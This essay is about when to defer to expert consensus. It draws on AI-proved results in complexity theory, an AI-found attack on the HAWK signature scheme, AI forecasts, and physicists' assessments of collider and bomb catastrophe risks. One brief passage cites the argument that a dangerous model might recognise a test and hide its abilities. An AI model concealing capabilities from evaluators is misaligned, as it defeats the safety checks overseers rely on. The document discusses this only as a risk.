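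Failed attempts to find a faster algorithm are some evidence that none exists. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warned that computer scientists could be too sceptical if they refused to believe anything without proof. But the strength of this evidence depends on how different the attempts were. Suppose a faster algorithm has a 50% chance of existing, and each serious attempt would have a 5% chance of finding it if it did. After 50 independent failures, the chance that it exists falls to 7%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that any such algorithm needs an idea that nobody in the field would think of. Fifty failures then leave the chance at 26%, and further failures can't lower it below 23%. An AI that searches differently can find an algorithm that another hundred people with the same training would miss.

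The AI's idea was apparently within human understanding. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. The AI's proof suggests that researchers in the field had given too much weight to their own failures, although a proof often looks easy once somebody has found it.

The strength of the earlier consensus is also unclear. Gasarch called the hypothesis "widely believed". But according to the abstract of *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, an Institute for Advanced Study talk by one of Paturi's collaborators, there was no consensus on it or on a stronger version. Williams told colleagues in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that he thought the stronger version was false and that this was the minority opinion. The refutation proved him right, so an outsider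 looking for dissenting specialists would have found at least one good one.

### How wrong were the complexity theorists?

The refutation changes the theory much more than what computers can do. Ignoring the unknown constant and using logarithms to base 2, the fraction in the formula equals 1 for a problem with 65,536 variables, so the algorithm does no better there than trying every possibility. The fraction falls to one half only when *n* reaches 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version would ever beat the methods practical programs already use. He had also pointed out that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that conclusions drawn from a false hypothesis may still be true.

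Several other famous conjectures in the field fell or became theorems in 2026.

| Conjecture | Result |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about *n*² steps | False, *n*^1.9992 is enough |
| Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about *n*³ steps | False, *n*^2.9995 is enough, at least for whole-number distances |
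| Unique Games: for certain problems, even approximate answers are hard to find | True |
| VP ≠ VNP: no short series of additions and multiplications computes a quantity called the permanent | True |
| Aaronson–Ambainis: quantum computers have no large advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs | True |

The three false conjectures were all claims that known algorithms were close to the best possible. Very small improvements disproved two of them. For a list of a billion numbers, cutting the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, if everything else stays the same. Decades of failure to find better algorithms had been good evidence that no big improvement was within reach, but poor evidence that no improvement existed.

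The other three conjectures turned out as their supporters expected. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, noted that researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for the field's biggest question, P versus NP, since the late 1970s. In another post, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he said he had predicted the answer in 2009.

Six conjectures chosen for their fame can't show how often specialists are right. Data on a wider range of problems don't suggest that AI mostly overturns what mathematicians believe. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems on which OpenAI reported results in October. Among the most-discussed problems, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human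 results over the previous decade. These figures are only a rough guide, because a counterexample does not always refute a popular view.

Specialists were much worse at predicting when AI would solve the problems. Gasarch published his past predictions about Unique Games in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In January 2026 he expected one in 10 to 20 years, but it came seven months later. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and admitted four years later that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself. He says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes P versus NP needs techniques it won't come up with on its own.

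### Two years of trying to break HAWK

Cryptographers rarely have an absolute proof that a scheme is secure, so they publish a design, invite others to attack it, and trust it more the longer it survives. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. A key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

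Attacks found without AI have surprised cryptographers in the same way. SIKE, a candidate for an earlier standard, had survived more than four years of review when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Review exists because some candidates will fail, so HAWK's failure is weaker evidence against cryptographers' judgement than it first appears.

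Two years of failed attacks should count for less than several decades of them. A version of Laplace's rule gives a rough comparison. If an idea has survived *n* years of attempts, the chance that it falls during the next *m* years' worth of effort is:

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

| Idea | Years survived | One more year of ordinary effort | Ten years' worth of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | 2 | 25% | 77% |
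| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 | 3% | 26% |

The rule initially treats every yearly failure rate as equally likely. This is too pessimistic for a careful design, so the differences between the figures matter more than their exact values. The last column shows what happens if AI compresses ten years of attempts into a few months. A consensus that was safe to rely on at the old rate of effort can become doubtful even if no one in the field has made a mistake.

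Specialists in other fields also make both kinds of claim, some about fixed limits and some about what past searches have found. Chemical bonds limit the power of explosives, and no amount of searching will change that. But "nobody has found a reliable way to do this reaction" describes past searches, so an outsider who expects AI to search much harder has good reason to trust it less as a guide to what AI will find. Chemists and biologists still need laboratories to test their ideas, so AI cannot increase the number of attempts as easily as it can in mathematics.

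### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

AI experts have also expected too much. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton knew as much as anyone about networks that recognise images, but he had no special knowledge of how hospitals work.

Mousa (2025) described what happened instead in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, for Works in Progress. American regulators had approved more than 700 AI models for radiology. Yet in 2025 training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Many of the models recognised only a few conditions, and they often did worse in hospitals that had not supplied their training data. Insurers and regulators also made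 it hard to use the models without a doctor.

Reading images was also a smaller part of the job than Hinton's forecast implied. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. If AI did all the reading instantly, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that, and doctors tend to order more scans when scanning becomes faster and cheaper.

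In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI may yet reduce the number of radiologists. But a radiologist needs at least five years of training after medical school, so a country that had stopped training them in 2016, as he advised, would have had a serious shortage by 2025.

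### Test scores and effects in the world

Hinton predicted two things: how well AI would read images, and what would then happen to a profession. Among the forecasts that can now be scored, those about AI's abilities have differed in accuracy from those about its effects on professions.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI questions in the 2022 tournament | Test performance | AI did better than both groups expected | Too cautious |
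| AI matches top virologists after 2030 | Test performance | It did so by 2025 | Too cautious |
| Gasarch in 2026: Unique Games in 10 to 20 years | Solving a research problem | Seven months | Too cautious |
| 27% of novices with AI finish Active Site's tasks | Practical effect | 5.2% did | Too bold |
| Hinton: no need to train more radiologists | Practical effect | Demand for them grew | Too bold |

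Experts have underestimated what AI could do on tests and overestimated how soon those abilities would matter in practice. The evidence that they underestimated test performance is stronger, because it includes written probabilities from well over a hundred people, while the evidence on practical effects depends on one trial of 2025 models and one remark that people remember because it was wrong. Active Site's forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. Nobody has collected a large set of old forecasts about AI's effects on jobs, medicine or crime and scored them all.

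Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because a test contains only the part of a job that someone can write down and mark. Whether a high score leads to change in the world usually also depends on patients, equipment, laws and other people's habits, and specialists know those obstacles better than AI researchers do.

In mathematics, cryptography and much of software, an outsider should expect practical effects soon after test scores rise. A proof is useful as soon as somebody has checked it, and an attack on a signature scheme works as soon as someone has written it down. The signature scheme HAWK was dropped a day after Anthropic published an attack on it. Practical effects could also come quickly for some of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, such as AI systems that break into computers. Other dangers, such as building a pathogen or a factory, still involve laboratories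 and materials.

### Two forecasts from 2026

Forecasters still disagree by decades about AI's progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May, of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

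The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published much earlier dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

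The gap is partly due to differences between the questions. The panel's milestone requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation, so one difficult occupation could delay it for years, whereas the group's 2027 date concerns only AI research. The panel also answered before that autumn's results in mathematics and complexity theory. But the group's milestone for virtually all tasks is at least as demanding as the panel's, and six months of news can hardly explain a difference of 20 years.

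Specialists and superforecasters have both predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did, which counts against the panel's dates. The record of past forecasts also gives some reason to doubt the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, and going from faster research to superhuman performance at nearly everything requires several further steps. Its forecasts have also changed quickly. Before the November update, even the author with the earliest dates gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029. New evidence can justify such a change, but a forecast that moves this far in one update could move back just as easily.

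The end of 2027 will test the two groups' forecasts, but one outcome would be much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a reader trusts both groups equally, and takes the AI Futures Project to give a 50% chance, and the panel a 5% chance, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then. If it does, the reader should become 91% confident that the AI Futures Project had the better view. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only from 50% to about 34%, because the AI Futures Project had always said it might take longer.

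## Does the possibility of extinction change how far to defer?

People can correct a wrong forecast of AI's progress later, but there may be nobody left to correct specialists who wrongly conclude that something cannot destroy the world. Outsiders might therefore have reason to defer less when extinction is at stake. Physicists have twice had to judge whether their own experiments could end life on Earth.

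### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

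In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against the idea that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed when the air was extremely hot, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have heated it that much.

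The physicists ended their report by asking for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this request with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources but called for more research. OpenAI released the model anyway, much as the army had tested the bomb. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because they wrote their report a year after the first test. They had already rejected the idea during the war, probably for similar reasons.

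Compton reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in the 1946 report for calculating such a figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

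Later work supported Bethe. In 1979 physicists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated that even the oceans could not burn unless they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb went off in them. But bomb designers also made mistakes. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to release 4 to 8 megatons, and it released 15, because they had not counted the energy that one form of lithium would add. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

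### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start colliding gold nuclei at high energy. Some people worried that this might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but mentioned another possibility, strangelets. He thought these could not plausibly cause a disaster either. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If it were stable and negatively charged, it could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself.

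Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), gave theoretical reasons why such strangelets were very unlikely to exist, and why the collider was unlikely to make one if they did. They also noted that cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface over its lifetime, at the energies of an earlier accelerator, without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, made a similar argument from the rarity of exploding stars and called the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

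Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to how both groups described these results. He multiplied each upper limit on the risk by the world's population of 6 billion to get the expected number of deaths.

| Upper limit on the chance of destroying the Earth in ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions: 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
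| Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, main result: 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, more cautious assumptions: 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thought a limit of 2 in 100 million could not show by itself that the collider was safe, because multiplying it by the world's population gives 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven reviewers had said in their first version that even limits of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed this after Kent criticised it. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His own paper described the collider as safe to run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, running it that long would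 bring one expected catastrophe, or a 63% chance of at least one.

The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If cosmic rays were expected to have produced *N* dangerous strangelets there by now, the Moon's chance of surviving was *e*^−*N*. The reviewers' limits correspond to *N* = 1, at which the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires *N* = 3, so the limits should have been three times as high.

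Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), had pointed out that flaws in the limits did not affect the theoretical arguments. But the Brookhaven reviewers had at first presented the limits as reassuring enough by themselves, and did not stress that the theoretical arguments were sufficient until they revised their paper. Kent's main objection was to the step from a probability to the word "safe", which also requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Particle physicists have no special training in making that judgement.

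### Black holes and white dwarfs

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced similar questions about its more powerful Large Hadron Collider. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that about 250,000 cosmic rays hit the Earth every second with enough energy to match the collider's collisions. Since the Earth formed, these rays have caused as many collisions as about 100,000 such colliders would in their working lives.

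But a cosmic ray hits something at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole created there could move slowly enough to stay inside the Earth. Nearly all physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which no one had observed.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, shared that expectation but worked out what would happen if it were wrong. An electrically charged black hole from a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival shows that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral one might pass through the Earth but would stop inside a white dwarf or neutron star, which is far denser.

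In the theories that allow such black holes, gravity becomes unusually strong below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly before the solar system reached its natural end. If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Every distance falls into at least one of these ranges.

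CERN announced that its Scientific Policy Committee had unanimously endorsed the review. But Mangano co-wrote both the review and the paper it relied on, and four of the review's five authors worked at CERN. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would be, although any physicist could check their published calculations.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

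Mangano once put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of anything that rests on a long argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe, *A* the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬*A* the statement that it is not. Then:

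P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A specialist who calls something impossible sets P(*X*|*A*) to zero, but the second term remains. This applies to Smalley's claim that self-replicating nanomachines would never arrive.

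Ord and colleagues had several reasons to think that one in a thousand was a low estimate for the chance of a flaw. A statistical model suggested that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A search routine in a standard software library contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years. The analysis by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

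Some of this evidence is a poor match for physics, and many errors do not change a paper's conclusion. About 11% of statistical results in samples from two leading journals contained mistakes, but most came from rounding or copying. The history of the collider argument is more relevant. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They proposed a new limit on the risk based on how late the Earth formed, and Ord and colleagues treated this as a repair to the argument.

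Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the repair also contained a fundamental error, because the Earth's formation date provides no evidence of how often planets are destroyed later. Ord and colleagues also made a mistake when they repeated the popular story that radioactivity explains Kelvin's error. They admitted that their own argument might be flawed, but showed that this would matter less than it seems. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should trust the report's estimate of one in a billion, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

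The least well-supported number in their example is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. They acknowledged that nobody knows what this number should be, but thought it overly bold to set it below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider without a substantial argument. If a safety argument is flawed, readers only return to what they would have believed without it. If one theoretical argument against strangelets failed, several others would still stand. A second, independent argument also lowers the estimated risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, both will fail only one time in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion.

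### Believing the experts and checking anyway

The severity of an outcome is not evidence of how likely it is. A person can therefore adopt a field's probability estimate and still treat the danger differently because so much is at stake. Jurors do something similar when they think a defendant is probably guilty but acquit because reasonable doubt remains. The title of Price (2023), *Big Bang, Low Bar*, sums up the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

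Some invented figures show how much this changes. Suppose an independent check costs $10 million and would find half of all serious flaws in a safety argument, while cancelling the project would cost $5 billion. The report's estimate of the risk is again one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw is again one in a thousand. The table counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Cost of the check per expected life saved | Cost of cancelling per expected life saved |
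|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | $2,500 | $624,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | $2.5 million | $313 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | $2.5 billion | $625 million |

American regulators typically value a life saved at more than $10 million. By that standard, someone who believed the middle row should pay for the check but go ahead with the project if it found nothing. The top row would justify even cancelling the project, and the bottom row would justify neither the check nor cancellation. So an outsider who mostly accepts the experts' view can have good reason to ask for a second team or a public review, but usually not to demand that the work stop.

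Giddings and Mangano's paper is a good model for such a check. Although they believed that black holes evaporate, they spent dozens of pages analysing what would happen if black holes didn't. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) made a similar analysis for a collider that has not been built, in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team should try to prove the danger real while another assesses it neutrally, with each criticising the other's work.

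Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttle programme lost two craft in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. The engineers were the specialists, so the case supports caution but gives outsiders no reason to overrule specialists.

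### Does this justify alarm about everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that where there is no plausible way for an action to cause a catastrophe, *not* doing it is just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. The formula therefore doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. But someone has to decide which dangers are plausible, and specialists are usually the best judges of that, so the argument still involves deferring to them at an earlier stage. Jaffe and colleagues warned that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by dropping the theories in doubt and keeping the well-tested physics of how matter falls and stars age.

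Caution can also be dangerous. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström replies that people could not accept a 2% risk for each new model, because after 35 models the chance of extinction would be more than half.

A different problem arises when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise makes the expected gain greater than the value of the wallet. Counting future generations creates the same problem. A one in a million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths, but if 10¹⁶ people might otherwise live in future, the expected loss is 10 billion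 lives. Häggström notes that with some estimates of how many people could live in space, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives an expected loss of trillions. Anyone who acted on such calculations could not cross the street, since an accident might conceivably start a chain of events that ended in global disaster.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would avoid the problem, but then someone could make a large risk acceptable by dividing it into many small ones. In practice, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is rarely worth using in a calculation, because nobody can tell it from 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁴⁰. The case for checking the colliders did not depend on such numbers. Checking took only a few physicists' time, and there was a specific gap in the argument about cosmic rays.

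Outsiders' arguments for danger also fail at least as often as specialists' arguments for safety. Most challenges to a scientific consensus are wrong, and every prediction that the world was about to end has failed, although nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Walter Wagner, a trained nuclear physicist, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting (reported in Physics World), but it ran without doing harm. That does not show how large the risk was, because the collider would almost certainly have done no harm whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in a billion.

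Suppose only one such alarm in 1,000 is justified. Checking all 1,000 at $10 million each would cost $10 billion, which is worth spending if it prevents extinction. Cancelling a $5 billion project after every alarm would cost $5 trillion. The poor record of alarms is therefore a strong reason not to stop work on an outsider's word, but a weak reason not to check. Kent had more success than Wagner because he found a specific mistake, and the reviewers accepted the correction.

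### Why AI is a different kind of case

Collisions like those in the colliders had already happened many times in nature, but there is no comparable record of what happened to planets that built superintelligent AI. Häggström thinks testing the AI systems themselves is a poor substitute for such a record, because a model capable enough to be dangerous might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. In his view, developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model.

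The probabilities are also higher than in Pascal's mugging. Even the median superforecaster's estimate, a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, means 32 million expected deaths in today's population. Someone who deferred entirely to the superforecasters would have ample reason to support safety research and outside inspections, without relying on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Price makes the same reply to people who compare worry about AI to Pascal's mugging.

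These figures are judgements, however, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, and that he puts the danger at 90% himself. If Bethe was right, the original Compton figure did not come from a calculation either. A company that published such a number would at least have to defend its reasoning, but the number would not be a measurement.

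The formula of Ord and colleagues barely changes a probability of a few per cent but lowers a very high one. Suppose an argument, if sound, would make catastrophe 95% likely. A reader who gives it an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5%, gets a total risk of (0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.5), or 50%. To stay near 95%, the reader would have to be almost certain of every step in the argument, including those about what goals AI systems would have.

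## What procedure should decide how far to defer?

Someone who accepts that specialists' views deserve some weight still has to decide how much to give them in a particular dispute. In an interview excerpted in *Karnofsky on forecasting and what science does*, Robert Wiblin asked Karnofsky when an expert consensus can be trusted. Karnofsky said it was hard to generalise and that he sometimes wished he had written out his model more explicitly. Several people, including Karnofsky, have written out parts of such a model.

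### What the published proposals tell a researcher to do

In *Trusting Expert Consensus*, Chris Hallquist advises starting with the size of the majority. If almost all experts agree, with dissenters no more common than the few per cent of people who give absurd answers in any survey, the majority view should nearly always outweigh a non-expert's. A smaller but still strong majority is good evidence, but other evidence might outweigh it. When experts are divided, Hallquist thinks non-experts can often form their own opinions, whereas Lewis advises them to have little confidence in any answer.

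One of Hallquist's rules, which later circulated among effective altruists, is that a researcher should discount an expert opinion that someone could have predicted from facts with no bearing on whether it is true. For example, *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* notes that about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all the philosophers in the same survey. People who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject, so the 70% is little evidence of how strong the arguments are.

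This test is easy to use against almost any group. Godfrey (2013) used it in *When Trusting the Expert Consensus Is Wrong* to reject Hallquist's conclusion about biblical scholars, whose opinions Godfrey considered entirely predictable. A critic could say the same about AI safety researchers, many of whom joined the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. A fairer test would compare what specialists believe now with what they believed before they joined their field. If 80 of 100 specialists believed a claim when they started and only 70 believe it now, the net shift counts against the claim, even though most still accept it.

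In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky recommends occasionally setting aside trust in other people and studying a narrow question until one can keep up with its experts. He did this with mosquito nets, which charities hand out to prevent malaria. Rigorous trials had found that nets save lives, but in some of them staff visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets properly, which charities do not do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now use. Some data that seemed to show nets reducing malaria were actually estimates based on the assumption that they do.

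After this work, Karnofsky still thought the usual case for nets was roughly right, though he worried that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide. Such investigations take so long that he bases about 99% of his beliefs on trust, but they help him decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject closely, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. He judges them by whether they are thoughtful and responsive, not just by whether they agree with him, because outsiders can easily misunderstand the part they have studied.

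Under the approach that Lewis credits to Drexler, a researcher would work out that the value of nets depends on how many people sleep under them, how resistant the mosquitoes are and how common malaria is, then ask specialists for each figure. This takes much less time than Karnofsky's method, but it relies more on the researcher listing the right factors, some of which Karnofsky found only by reading the original trials.

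### A combined procedure

These proposals deal with different parts of the problem, so the procedure below combines them with the tests of expertise that Goldman, Kahneman and Klein proposed. The combination is new, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Split the question into claims that could be true or false separately, and write down how they combine.
2. Find out which field, if any, has studied each claim. If none has, leave the claim open instead of giving it to the nearest respectable profession.
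3. Check whether specialists get clear feedback on claims of this kind, and whether they reached their opinions independently.
4. Ask several specialists the exact question, including any assumptions about AI, and get a probability or a range from each.
5. Show them the argument that seems to conflict with their view, then ask for their numbers again.
6. Decide how much weight their answers deserve compared with one's own.
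7. Record one's own-view credence, the specialists' credence and the combined figure, along with what would show each to be wrong.

Asking experts for a number matters because their public statements may not reveal what they believe. *Deference for Bayesians* argues that experts often rely too narrowly on published studies, and gives scepticism about face masks as an example. A health body that says there is no good evidence that masks work may mean only that no trial has shown it. Its members might still think masks probably help, so an outsider who took the statement to mean that masks probably don't work would be deferring to a view that few of them held.

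Specialists should record their estimates before they see the argument, so that any change is visible. Lewis described something close to this test in the discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*. MIRI had developed new theories of how a rational agent should make decisions, and some academic decision theorists had attended its workshops or read its papers. According to Lewis, their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. Those reactions count against MIRI's theories, but we have only Lewis's impression of them, and nobody had recorded what the academics thought beforehand.

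If the researcher can guess how large each side's errors are and how far the specialists share the same errors, the variance formula gives a starting weight for the specialists' view. The researcher should then show the specialists the argument and adjust that weight according to their response. If the specialists move most of the way towards the argument, little disagreement remains. If they explain what is wrong with it, the researcher should also lower their own-view credence, because they have learned something about the subject itself.

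Another commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one at a time. Each person combined their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate when people relied about 78% on that average and 22% on their own observation, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The 78% figure depends on everyone being equally skilled, so it does not apply to specialists and outsiders, but the result supports Lewis's advice that people publish the credences they would hold before deferring to others.

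### How much computation does the human brain perform?

AI forecasts sometimes start from the computing power needed to do everything a brain can. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, used such a figure to estimate the cost of an AI worker. Although Carlsmith (2020) trained in philosophy, he consulted more than 30 experts on this figure for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer does each second.

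His preferred method was to estimate what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate each signal, then:

lowest estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

highest estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

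A second method uses physics to set an upper limit on how many operations the brain can do per second. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations than that. Carlsmith did not think this argument was airtight, though several of the experts were confident in it or in similar arguments.

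He also considered scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex, parts of the brain whose work computers can partly imitate. He gave this less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does or how typical the retina is of the rest of the brain. Estimates based on some recent models of neurons in the retina were higher. Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He stressed that neuroscientists had no consensus.

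The first two steps of the procedure divide the question like this:

| Part of the question | Who has studied it | How far an outsider should defer |
|---|---|---|
| How many synapses there are and how often they pass on signals | Neuroscientists | Almost completely |
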